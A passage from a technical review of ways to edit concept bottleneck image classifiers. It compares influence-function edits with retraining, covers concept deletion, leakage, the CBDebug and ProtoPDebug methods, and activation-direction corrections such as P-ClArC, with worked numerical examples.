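| Delete examples, OAI | 0.8811 | 0.8472 | 0.8797 | 319.37 | 2.50 |
| Delete examples, CUB | 0.7838 | 0.7623 | 0.7827 | 86.20 | 0.65 |
| Delete examples, CelebA | 0.3797 | 0.3536 | 0.3748 | 325.62 | 2.49 |

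The EK-FAC edits took about 0.8% of the retraining time in all six cases, which makes them over 100 times faster. Besides the mistaken 22–30% figure, the published text describes editing as only "more than three times faster". Continuing to train the existing model on the corrected data for the same two or three minutes would be a fairer comparison than full retraining, but neither paper includes this baseline.

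The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because so few labels changed. The EK-FAC edits always came within 0.005 of retraining, no more than the typical variation between runs. CUB has 112 concepts, so changing one label in 3% of the photographs alters only about 180 of some 670,000 labels, or 0.03%. For OAI, with ten concepts, the share is 0.3%. Retraining after such a small change should produce nearly the same model as before, so an edit that did nothing should also come close to retraining.

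The comparison therefore needs the unedited model's score, which Hu and colleagues' table omits. For the deletion test, Lin and colleagues' data-addition experiment provides a substitute, because it includes models retrained on all the data, which are equivalent to the models before any deletion. They also added a fourth dataset, Derm7pt, which has 1,011 images of skin lesions and seven concepts used to diagnose melanoma.

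| Dataset | F1, trained on all data | F1, retrained without 3% | F1, edited to remove 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAI | 0.8801 | 0.8811 | 0.8799 |
| CUB | 0.7987 | 0.7838 | 0.7851 |
| CelebA | 0.3830 | 0.3797 | 0.3754 |
| Derm7pt | 0.7850 | 0.7753 | 0.7728 |

On OAI and CelebA, the unedited model was slightly closer to the retrained one than the edited model was, though all these differences are within the variation between runs. On CUB and Derm7pt, retraining without the deleted examples lowered the score by 1 to 1.5 points, and editing lowered it by about the same amount.

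The matching fall in score is some evidence that the edit reproduces the effect of deletion, but it is weaker evidence than a matching rise would be, because a badly computed edit also lowers the score. In the first table, the plain version scored 2 to 3 points below retraining, which Hu and colleagues attribute to Hessians that are hard to invert accurately.

Larger edits gave similar results. On CUB, Hu and colleagues varied the share of edited examples from 1% to 10%, and the EK-FAC edit generally scored about 0.0025 below retraining. Even the 10% setting is still a very mild test of correcting concept labels, because it alters less than 0.1% of CUB's concept labels if each edited photograph has one changed label.

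F1 is also a coarse measure for comparing the models, because two models can have the same score but make different predictions for many birds. Counting how often the edited and retrained models' predictions match would be more informative, especially for the concepts whose labels changed.

### Traces of the deleted photographs

An operator who deletes a person's data for privacy reasons needs to know whether the model still holds traces of it. A membership inference attack tests for these traces by estimating from the model's outputs whether a given example was in the training data. It often works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on.

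Hu and colleagues applied an attack of this kind to 200 training photographs and 200 test photographs from CUB. The attack gives each photograph a score, and a higher score means it looks more like training data. The training photographs averaged 0.0635 and the test photographs 0.0495. After an edit to delete the training photographs, their average fell to 0.0521, which closed about 81% of the gap between the two groups.

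The fall in scores suggests that the deletion code moves the weights in the right direction, because counting the photographs twice would probably have raised their scores. It is weaker evidence that the erasure is complete. An edit that made the model less confident about everything could also lower the scores, so the test needs a comparison with training photographs that were not deleted. A model retrained without the 200 photographs would show how low the scores should go. An average can also hide a few photographs that remain easy to recognise, which matters if each belongs to a different person.

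Lin and colleagues report the same three averages as the earlier paper, so their paper does not add a second test. Their retraining scores and times for concept-label changes and deletions on OAI, CUB and CelebA are also identical. They ran new edits but compared them with the same baselines.

### Removing errors added on purpose

Lin and colleagues' noise-removal experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier tests, because it starts with a damaged model that has room to improve. They damaged CUB's training data in three ways:

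- They gave 10% of the photographs a wrong class label.
- They flipped 10% of the individual concept labels across the dataset.
- They chose 10% of the concepts and flipped their values for part of the photographs.

They trained a model on the damaged data, then compared editing the model to remove the errors' effects with retraining it on cleaned data. When the class labels were wrong, deleting the mislabelled photographs with a closed-form edit raised accuracy from about 77.3% to about 79.6% and F1 from about 0.769 to 0.782. An edit with no effect would have left both figures unchanged, so this is the best evidence in either paper that the edits repair something. Accuracy also rose after the other two repairs, and for the flipped concept labels the edited model's F1 was within 0.003 of the retrained model's.

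However, an influence function is least necessary for correcting wrong class labels. Both papers use sequential training, so a wrong class label cannot damage *g*. An operator could refit *f* without the mislabelled photographs, or with their correct labels, and get exactly the result of retraining. This would also keep those photographs' concept labels, about 67,000 correct entries in this experiment, which the three-part deletion removes from *g* for no benefit. The experiment would be more informative if it included this refit as a baseline.

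Lin and colleagues also knew which entries were wrong because they had introduced the errors themselves. A list from a real error detector would miss some bad labels and include some good ones. The edit would then apply the detector's mistakes as accurately as the real corrections, deleting good photographs or changing correct concept labels to wrong ones.

### Ten repairs in a row

Errors often come to light gradually, so an operator may want to edit a model more than once. The influence formulas assume that the model starts at the minimum of its loss, where the gradients add up to zero, but an approximate edit leaves it slightly away from the new minimum. The next edit does not correct this, so the approximation errors might build up.

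Lin and colleagues tested this by repairing the same kinds of damage in ten rounds. Each round fixed a tenth of the errors and started from the previous round's edited model. With wrong class labels, accuracy again rose from about 77.3% to 79.6%, and finished less than 0.2 percentage points below retraining. With flipped concept labels, the edited model improved alongside the retrained one. Errors introduced by the edits did not visibly accumulate in either case.

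One reason may be that a straight-line approximation is more accurate over small steps. In the ten-photograph example, removing three positives at once gives 0.22, but the true answer is 0.143. Removing them one at a time, and recomputing the curvature each time, gives 0.34, then 0.267, then 0.175, so the final error is less than half as large. Splitting a big correction into several rounds may therefore be better than making it all at once, if the operator can spare a few more minutes of computing.

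Ten rounds is still a small number for a model in regular use. An operator planning hundreds of edits could add the leftover gradient to each new step, to pull the weights back towards the minimum, and retrain occasionally to check for drift.

Editing appears to keep somewhat less of the improvement from retraining than the figure of over 99% that Lin and colleagues state. In their results with wrong class labels, editing raised accuracy by 2.3 points and retraining may have raised it by up to 0.2 points more, so the share could be as low as 92%. A figure of 99% fits the ratio of accuracy after editing to accuracy after retraining, which would be high even if editing had achieved much less.

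### Why concept errors did so little harm

Of the three faults Lin and colleagues tested, wrong class labels did the most damage, but they lowered accuracy by only two or three points. Flipping 10% of the concept labels did less harm. This conflicts with results on the same dataset from Park and colleagues, who found that flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered species accuracy by almost 17 points and that wrong class labels did far less harm. Ten percent of CUB's concept labels is about 11 wrong entries per photograph, so the small effect in Lin and colleagues' test needs an explanation.

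The timing of the flips could explain this. Lin and colleagues prepared CUB with the usual majority vote within each species. If they flipped the labels before the vote, the vote would have reversed nearly all of their effect. Suppose 80% of a species' photographs have "black wing" marked present. After 10% of the labels flip, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which is still a clear majority. Only concepts with a share close to half would be likely to change. Park and colleagues' flips reached the labels that the model trained on.

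The training scheme also differs. Park and colleagues' main results use independent training, in which *f* cannot adapt to less reliable scores from *g*, as it partly can in sequential training. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since their sequential model did almost as badly as their independent one when they flipped 40% of the labels, but it might matter more when only 10% are flipped.

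The wrong class labels may also have been distributed differently. Park and colleagues spread theirs across all the other species, which does less harm than concentrating them on one.

The third kind of damage confines errors to 10% of the concepts, so *f* can use the about 100 others instead. Flipping a concept's label in only some photographs does harm because it makes the concept inconsistent. Flipping it in every photograph would remove no information, since "black wing" would then mean "no black wing" and *f* could reverse the sign of its weight.

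Park and colleagues' results better indicate how much harm concept errors can do, because they cover several error rates, two datasets and repeated runs. They also show that a repair could be harder than those Lin and colleagues attempted. With 20% of the labels flipped, an edit would have to raise species accuracy from about 50% to 74% by changing a deep network whose concept scores are wrong for many birds. A first-order estimate is least reliable for changes that large. Retraining that model on CUB would take about an hour and a half on the graphics card Hu and colleagues used, so an operator who has the corrected labels would do better to retrain.

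## Removing a spurious concept from the bottleneck

An operator can delete a spurious concept in seconds by setting its weights in the label predictor *f* to zero. In one set of tests, this edit, with a small adjustment, gained almost half as much accuracy as fine-tuning on suitable photographs. In another set, it made the model much worse because the model had learned little besides the deleted concepts. Refitting *f* on the same data often fails as well, since *f* can rely on a related concept instead of the deleted one. The most successful repair so far also changes the training data so that the background predicts the class less well.

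### Setting the weights to zero

In the toy model of crows and gulls, a crow on a beach scored 0.7 for "crow" and 2.0 for "gull", because "water in the background" had a weight of +4 for gulls. Setting both water weights to zero changes the scores to 1.6 and −1.6, so the model correctly predicts "crow". Unlike a test-time intervention, this edit applies to every future photograph, and it needs no training data.

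Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits on their post-hoc CBMs. If *h*(*x*) stands for the already trained network's hidden activations for image *x*, and *v*ⱼ for a concept's direction in that layer, the concept's score is

*s*ⱼ(*x*) = ⟨*h*(*x*), *v*ⱼ⟩ / ‖*v*ⱼ‖²

which measures how far the activations extend along that direction. A linear *f* then learns to predict the class from these scores, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero and so leaves a short list for a person to read.

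The bottleneck lowered accuracy only slightly on the skin-lesion images of HAM10000, but on CIFAR-100, where the available concepts could not separate similar classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. For such cases, the researchers added a second linear predictor that uses the hidden layer directly to make up for what the concepts miss. This hybrid reached 68.0% on CIFAR-100.

The editing tests used MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by what else appears in them. In one of ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and the test photographs of tables had no dogs. The researchers knew which concept was spurious and tried two edits. Pruning sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. Normalisation then scales up the class's other weights until their absolute values add up to the old total. In the toy model, the weights for "gull"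 are −2, +2 and +4, so their absolute values add up to 8. After the +4 is pruned, normalisation doubles the other two to −4 and +4.

| Average accuracy | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and normalised | Fine-tuned on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Normalisation produced about two-thirds of the gain in the concepts-only model. A model that relies on dogs to recognise tables misses a table without a dog because its score for "table" is too low, and pruning the "dog" weight does not make up the shortfall. Normalisation scales up the remaining weights, so the table's own features count for more. Pruning alone still helped a little, probably because concept scores can be negative. A photograph without a dog may score below zero for "dog", which lowers the score for "table" when the "dog" weight is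 positive.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then let people choose what to delete. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers worked through nine scenarios without knowing which concept was spurious. In each, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario in 34 seconds. Their deletions raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. Choosing from the same ten concepts with knowledge of the test results gave 74.0%, so the participants came close to the best that deletion could do.

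All 30 participants improved the model on average, but only eight improved it in every scenario. These figures cover only the affected class, so an edit that made the model predict "table" too often would score well even if it caused mistakes on photographs of chairs.

### Adjusting the weights that remain

After a concept is deleted, *f*'s remaining weights are still the ones it learned while that concept was available. Retraining would change them, and it might change *g* too. Hu and colleagues estimate the retrained model with influence functions. An influence function gives a change for each existing weight, but the retrained model has fewer weights, a problem that does not arise with label corrections.

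Their solution is to pad the retrained model with a row of zeros in the last layer of *g*, where the deleted concept used to be. The padded model has as many weights as the original, and a linear *f* ignores the extra output, since any weight times zero is zero. The edit then has four steps:

1. Move *g* towards the best fit for the concepts that remain: *ḡ* = *g* − H_g⁻¹ Σ_kept ∇ℓ_C
2. Hold the deleted concept's row in *ḡ* at zero.
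3. Compute new scores for all training photographs and adjust *f* to them: *f̄* = *f* − H_f⁻¹ Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(*f*; *ḡ*)
4. Cut out the row of zeros and the matching weights in *f̄*.

H_g covers only the kept concepts, and H_f uses the new scores. Both updates are therefore proper Newton steps, so they should be more accurate than the label corrections, which update *f* using its old curvature.

If *g* ends in a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, a row of zeros gives a score of 0.5 instead of 0, so the programmer has to set the score to zero directly. A score that is always zero also leaves rows of zeros in H_f, so H_f has no inverse. Dropping the deleted concept's weights before computing H_f avoids this.

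Many CBMs do not need the edit of *g* at all. Suppose that the underlying network is frozen and each concept has its own separate set of weights *w*ⱼ on top of it. The concept loss is then a sum of separate terms:

L_C = L₁(*w*₁) + L₂(*w*₂) + … + L_k(*w*_k)

Training minimises each loss term separately, so the gradient of every term is zero. Deleting L₂ leaves the other terms at their minimum, and the formula for *ḡ* gives a change of exactly zero. In a network trained as a whole, the concepts share weights and only the total gradient is zero. When one concept's term is removed, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, so the shared weights have to change.

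Post-hoc CBMs keep the backbone frozen, so an operator can drop the concept, refit *f* on the saved scores of the others, and get the same model as full retraining would give. The influence formula is useful mainly for models like those of Hu and colleagues, who trained a whole ResNet-18 to predict the concepts.

### How closely the edit matches retraining

Hu and colleagues randomly deleted one of ten concepts from models trained on OAI, a knee X-ray dataset, and ten of 112 from models trained on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Lin and colleagues also tested on Derm7pt, a small skin-lesion dataset. The table compares the fast EK-FAC edit with retraining. The scores for models with all their concepts come from Lin and colleagues' experiment on adding data.

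| F1 score | All concepts | Retrained after deletion | Edited after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAI | 0.8801 | 0.8448 | 0.8403 |
| CUB | 0.7987 | 0.7811 | 0.7787 |
| CelebA | 0.3830 | 0.3776 | 0.3761 |
| Derm7pt | 0.7850 | 0.7697 | 0.7609 |

Deleting a concept changes a model more than correcting a few labels does, so deletion is a better test of the edit. On OAI, F1 fell by 3.5 points after retraining without the concept and by 4.0 after editing. On the first three datasets, the edit took less than 1% of the retraining time.

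However, the edits match retraining least well when they delete concepts. On Derm7pt, the edited model lost 2.4 points, while the retrained model lost 1.5. On CUB, the gap to retraining grew slightly as Lin and colleagues deleted more concepts, up to 20. When they cleaned up damaged concepts over ten rounds, the edited model stayed below the retrained one by a steady margin.

Neither paper compares the edit with the obvious alternative of leaving *g* alone and refitting *f*, which takes less compute. The tests also deleted concepts at random, so they do not show whether deletion makes a model less dependent on a spurious feature.

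### How a deleted concept comes back

Suppose that *f* adds up weighted concept scores and predicts "waterbird" when the total is above 1. The concepts include "webbed feet", "beach" and "harbour", and *g* gives any stretch of coast a score of 1 for "beach" and 0.8 for "harbour". Most waterbirds in the training data are on the coast, often with their feet out of sight, so *f* has learned weights of 1 for "webbed feet", 2 for "beach" and 0 for "harbour". The weight for "harbour" is 0 because the training penalises large weights, and "harbour" would need a weight of 2.5 to add as much to the total as "beach" does with 2.

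Here are the totals for four test photographs in which the feet happen to be visible, with wrong predictions in bold:

| Photograph | Feet | Beach | Harbour | Original total | "Beach" deleted | Deleted, then refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a beach | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.9 | **0.9** | 2.9 |
| Gull on a lawn | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| Crow on a beach | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | **2.1** | 0.1 | **2.1** |
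| Crow on a lawn | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Deleting "beach" corrects the prediction for the crow on the beach but misclassifies the gull beside it, because the model now classifies every bird as a landbird. Refitting *f* on the same training data gives "harbour" a weight of 2.5. Since 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, every prediction returns to what it was before the deletion. A reviewer reading the original weights would have had no reason to suspect "harbour" because its weight was zero.

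Enouen and Galhotra saw this happen on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird. The five strongest concepts for waterbirds in their post-hoc CBM included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After participants deleted the background concepts and the researchers refitted *f* in the ordinary way, "water" moved into the top five for waterbirds and "bamboo" into the top five for landbirds. The participants had reviewed only the concepts the model was using, roughly 10 to 30 of the several hundred on its list. Reviewing the whole list before refitting would probably have caught both.

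Beaches and harbours look alike, so even perfectly accurate scores for the two would overlap. Leakage can also make the scores for unrelated concepts overlap. For example, the score for "webbed feet" may rise a little whenever the sea is in view, even if no feet are visible.

### Leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the class.

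- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score for "webbed feet" carries more information about "beach" than the presence of webbed feet does.
- Leakage about the task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score carries more information about the class than the concept does.

A continuous concept score can also carry information unrelated to the concept, encoded in small differences such as that between 0.71 and 0.74. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this on artificial data in which the concept labels contain no information about the class. A model with continuous scores still classified the data accurately. Rounding its scores to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

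Some leakage can survive rounding, and rounding does not address concepts that really do occur together. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) traces leakage partly to concept lists that leave out information the task needs. One remedy it proposes is a side channel that passes the missing information to *f* separately from the named concepts. However, *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that the side channel makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

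The side channel also makes deletion harder, because nobody can delete a background feature that has no name. In the MetaShift tests, pruning and normalising raised accuracy by 5.6 points in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid models, which have such a channel, and by 9.4 points in the concepts-only models. In the user study the gains were nearly equal (9.4 and 9.9 points, respectively), so a side channel does not always prevent the repair.

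In models built on a frozen network, the remaining concept scores can still reveal a deleted concept. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* proves that if a network's activations lie in a space of *m* dimensions, *m* or more random linear scores are normally enough to reconstruct them exactly. Suppose that *m* is 100 and a model has 170 such scores. If an operator deletes 20 background concepts, a refitted *f* could still work out the background from the other 150. A penalty that limits *f* to a few concepts makes this harder. Real activations lie only approximately in such a space, but the result explains why a long concept list offers little protection.

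It is possible to measure leakage, at least roughly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, train one classifier to predict the class from the true concept labels *c* and another to predict it from those labels plus the model's scores *ĉ*. The leakage is the amount by which the scores reduce the remaining uncertainty:

I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

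H is entropy, estimated from each classifier's average loss. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, but they were noisy and occasionally negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a simpler test that replaces all of a model's concept scores with the true values. If *f* uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should rise or at least stay the same. Accuracy rose for three kinds of CBM but fell sharply for label-free CBMs, which suggests that label-free CBMs depend on extra information in their scores.

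Before deleting a concept, an operator could check how well the remaining scores predict that concept's score. If they predict the "beach" score accurately, a refitted *f* can reconstruct it.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage is always bad. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that can use only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. On CUB, shortening the list did the most damage to the models that allow the least leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes permitting leakage but training the model to predict well when a person supplies the true concepts, so that corrections still work.

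This is a reasonable argument for leaky models in general, but it does not apply to removing spurious concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit spurious correlations, but sets the concern aside because ordinary networks have the same weakness. Someone deleting a background feature is trying to fix that very weakness. Deletion also makes the concept list less complete, so retraining *g* and *f* jointly afterwards could encourage more leakage.

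### Weakening the link in the training data

As long as 95% of waterbirds appear over water, using the background helps any training method that simply fits the data. Enouen and Galhotra's CBDebug therefore changes the data before refitting. A person marks the spurious concepts, and the method deletes them and continues in four steps.

The deleted concepts' scores still show which photographs contain the unwanted feature. CBDebug records these scores for each training photograph as a list *v*ᵢ, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

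**Reweight.** The next step is to give each photograph a weight so that *v* no longer predicts the class *y*. CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the classes at random, which breaks any link between *v* and *y*. It then trains a classifier η to tell shuffled pairs from real ones and sets the weight to

*u*ᵢ = η(*y*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) / (1 − η(*y*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ))

where η(*y*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) is the estimated probability that the pair comes from the shuffled copy. A waterbird over land is rare in the real data but more common after shuffling, so η is high and the photograph gets a large weight. With a perfect classifier, *u* would equal P(*y*)P(*v*)/P(*y*, *v*), which removes the link completely.

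Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights that resulted from one person's choices on Waterbirds. The last column applies the ideal formula to the true backgrounds:

| Group | Training photographs | Average weight | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

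Before weighting, water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. After weighting, the shares are about 61% and 12%, so the background still helps predict the type of bird, but much less.

**Augment.** Large weights on a few photographs make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the common ones. It favours photographs with low weights, such as waterbirds over water. For models with text concepts, it blends the photograph with a picture of a spurious concept, such as bamboo, in a ratio of three to one. For models whose concepts are image patches, it pastes in patches that show the spurious concept. The class label stays the same, which teaches the model not to treat bamboo as evidence of a landbird.

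How much of a model CBDebug retrains depends on the model's design. In a post-hoc CBM, it refits only the linear layer *f*. In PIP-Net, which learns its own image-patch prototypes as concepts, it fine-tunes the whole network for 30 epochs, compared with 70 for the original training. This saves far less computation than a closed-form edit.

### Results with people and with a language model

Six computer science graduate students each marked concepts for two models on two datasets. The version of MetaShift used here asks for cats or dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations:

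| | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Removal alone | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Removal, ordinary training | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| Removal, reweighting only | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
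| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Removal alone hurt the post-hoc CBMs and slightly helped PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest the results differ because PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 concepts, so it has more concepts left to predict with than a post-hoc CBM, which uses 10 to 30.

The damage seems to contradict the MetaShift results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, where removal helped post-hoc CBMs, but the edits were different. They deleted a few concepts for one class, whereas Enouen and Galhotra deleted every marked concept for both classes of a two-class task. The larger deletion can bias *f* heavily towards one class, as in the beach example.

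CBDebug had the highest average in three of the four columns. On Waterbirds, it doubled the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy, but the standard deviation was 16 points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Reweighting alone did about as well there, so most of the benefit came from reweighting. The altered images mattered more for PIP-Net.

Part of the variation comes from the reviewers. Reviewers of the same post-hoc CBM agreed on only about half of the concepts they marked. For PIP-Net's image patches, agreement was 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift.

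Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old language model, which classified each concept in the post-hoc CBM as spurious or not based on its name. This let them add two datasets: CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and the spurious feature was gender, and ISIC, which contains skin-lesion images with distractions such as rulers and ink marks. The ISIC figures are AUROC, the chance (in percent) that the model rates a malignant lesion as more suspicious than a benign one, so guessing scores 50. The other figures are worst-group accuracy.

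| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Removal alone | 2.5 | 79.6 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Removal, ordinary refit | 38.0 | 83.0 | 22.2 | 37.7 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

The language model's choices worked about as well as the students' on the two datasets where both were tested. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, CBDebug improved the model from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing, which is still not good enough for clinical use.

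The concepts that replaced the deleted ones were not always sound either. On Waterbirds, the top five for each class all described birds, but on CelebA, the top five for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house".

CBDebug assumes that a concept is spurious for the whole task, so it cannot mark "water" as a bad reason to predict a gull but a good reason to predict a boat. Pruning the concept's weight for a single class can make that distinction. CBDebug also depends on the expert's judgement, and if the expert marks a useful concept as spurious, it will train the model to avoid that concept.

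Reweighting also requires training data that contains exceptions to the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds over land made it possible. If every training photograph of a table contained a dog, there would be no tables without dogs to give more weight to. An operator would then have to rely on altered images, edit the model's weights by hand or collect new photographs.

### Prototype models

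Deleting the weights of a spurious patch removes its influence from a prototype model, as it does for a concept in any CBM, but the network can learn a similar patch if training continues. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to prevent this. As Enouen and Galhotra describe it, the method stores the patches a person rejects in a "forget set" and, during further training, penalizes the network whenever its prototypes respond to them. This training changes the whole network, so the method cannot work on a post-hoc CBM, whose network stays frozen.

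In Enouen and Galhotra's tests on PIP-Net, ProtoPDebug barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 71.9% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and stayed at 52.4% on MetaShift. This is possibly because the penalty covers only the collected patches, so the network can still fit the training data better by finding other signs of water. Enouen and Galhotra developed a rival method, and they tested ProtoPDebug on a different prototype model from the ones it was designed for.

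Learning from Failure, which needs no expert, did better than ProtoPDebug in the same comparison. It gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. It reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, which was four points below CBDebug on Waterbirds and about one point below on MetaShift. These gaps are a fairer measure of what the human feedback added.

Donnelly and colleagues avoided retraining the network altogether in a 2025 paper on "Rashomon sets". A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that fit the training data almost equally well. They keep the network and its prototypes fixed and look for other last layers in this set. If *ŵ* is the best last layer, L its loss and H the Hessian, the set consists roughly of every *w* for which

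½(*w* − *ŵ*)ᵀ H (*w* − *ŵ*) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable rise in the loss. When a person rejects a prototype, the method searches the set for a last layer that gives it no weight. This takes little computation, so the person can see the result and try again. If no such layer exists, the model needs new prototypes, which according to Enouen and Galhotra the method can only pick from random patches.

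The same mathematics predicts that deleting concept *r* will raise the loss by about *w*ᵣ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵣᵣ) if the other weights adjust as well as they can, where [H⁻¹]ᵣᵣ is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. For "beach" in the earlier example, the rise is essentially zero because "harbour" can replace it. A very small rise for a concept with a large weight is therefore a warning that the spurious information is still available from other concepts.

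Staying inside a Rashomon set is also a problem when the training data is biased, because it only guarantees a close fit to that data. If the background predicts the class for 95% of the photographs, a last layer that ignored all signs of the background might fit them noticeably worse and fall outside the set. The layers left in the set would then be those that rely on a substitute for the background.

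## Suppressing a spurious feature inside the network

A skin-lesion classifier can depend on rulers in the images even if none of its concepts is called "ruler". The dependence is then in a hidden layer, so there is no concept to delete. Researchers have tried to find the direction in which the ruler shifts the layer's activations and cancel that shift. The fastest version needs no training, but it often greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. A short fine-tune usually works better. If balanced data is available, refitting the last layer is simpler, though studies of the other edits rarely include it as a baseline.

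### Finding the direction

Suppose *a*(*x*) is the list of activations that image *x* produces in one hidden layer, and call the layers after it the head. A concept direction is a vector along which these activations change when a feature is present. To fit one for rulers, an operator runs photographs with and without rulers through the network and compares their activations. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes the most common method, which is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc CBMs use this method.

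*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the direction that best separates two groups may not be the one that leads from one to the other. In a layer with two units, for example, a ruler might raise the first unit by 2, while paler skin raises both units equally. Photographs of average skin might then have activations of (2, 2) without a ruler and (4, 2) with one, and photographs of pale skin would have (4, 4) and (6, 4).

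The first unit minus the second is always 0 without a ruler and 2 with one, so the direction (1, −1) separates the groups perfectly. But adding a ruler moves the activations along (1, 0), and the −1 only cancels out skin tone.

Pahde and colleagues therefore use

*v* ∝ Σᵢ (*a*(*x*ᵢ) − *ā*)(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)

where *t*ᵢ is 1 if photograph *i* has the feature and 0 if not, and bars denote averages. This is proportional to the difference between the two groups' mean activations. In the example it gives (1, 0), as long as skin tones are equally mixed in both groups.

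*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) checked both methods by adding artifacts to images and measuring how the activations changed. It compared each method's directions with the average change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In VGG-16, an older image network, the mean difference scored above 0.9, while the boundary directions scored below 0.6.

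If rulers appear mostly beside benign moles, the mean difference will also include whatever distinguishes benign moles from malignant ones. An operator can avoid much of this by comparing images with copies that have the artifact pasted in. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds. The mean difference then had a similarity of 0.82 to the true changes, up from 0.56 with ordinary training images. The boundary direction reached only 0.10.

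Boundary directions are still useful for detecting a feature. Pahde and colleagues recommend them for post-hoc CBMs, where the label predictor needs scores that reliably separate images with a concept from those without it.

### Subtracting it from the activations

P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation) edits the activations each time the model runs. If *v* has length 1 and *z* is the mean activation of images without the artifact, the edited activations are

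*a*′ = *a* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*)

The product *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) measures how far the image lies from the clean average along *v*, and the formula subtracts that amount, so every image ends up with the same value along *v*, whether or not it contained the artifact.

In the example, *z* is (3, 3) if half of the clean photographs show pale skin. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that pale skin is rare enough for *z* to be about (2, 2). Suppose also that the head adds the two units together to get a score for skin tone. The table gives the activations, with the score after the equals sign:

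| Photograph | Before the edit | Mean difference removed | Boundary direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skin | (2, 2) = 4 | (2, 2) = 4 | (2, 2) = 4 |
| Average skin, ruler | (4, 2) = 6 | (2, 2) = 4 | (3, 3) = 6 |
| Pale skin | (4, 4) = 8 | (2, 4) = 6 | (4, 4) = 8 |
| Pale skin, ruler | (6, 4) = 10 | (2, 4) = 6 | (5, 5) = 10 |

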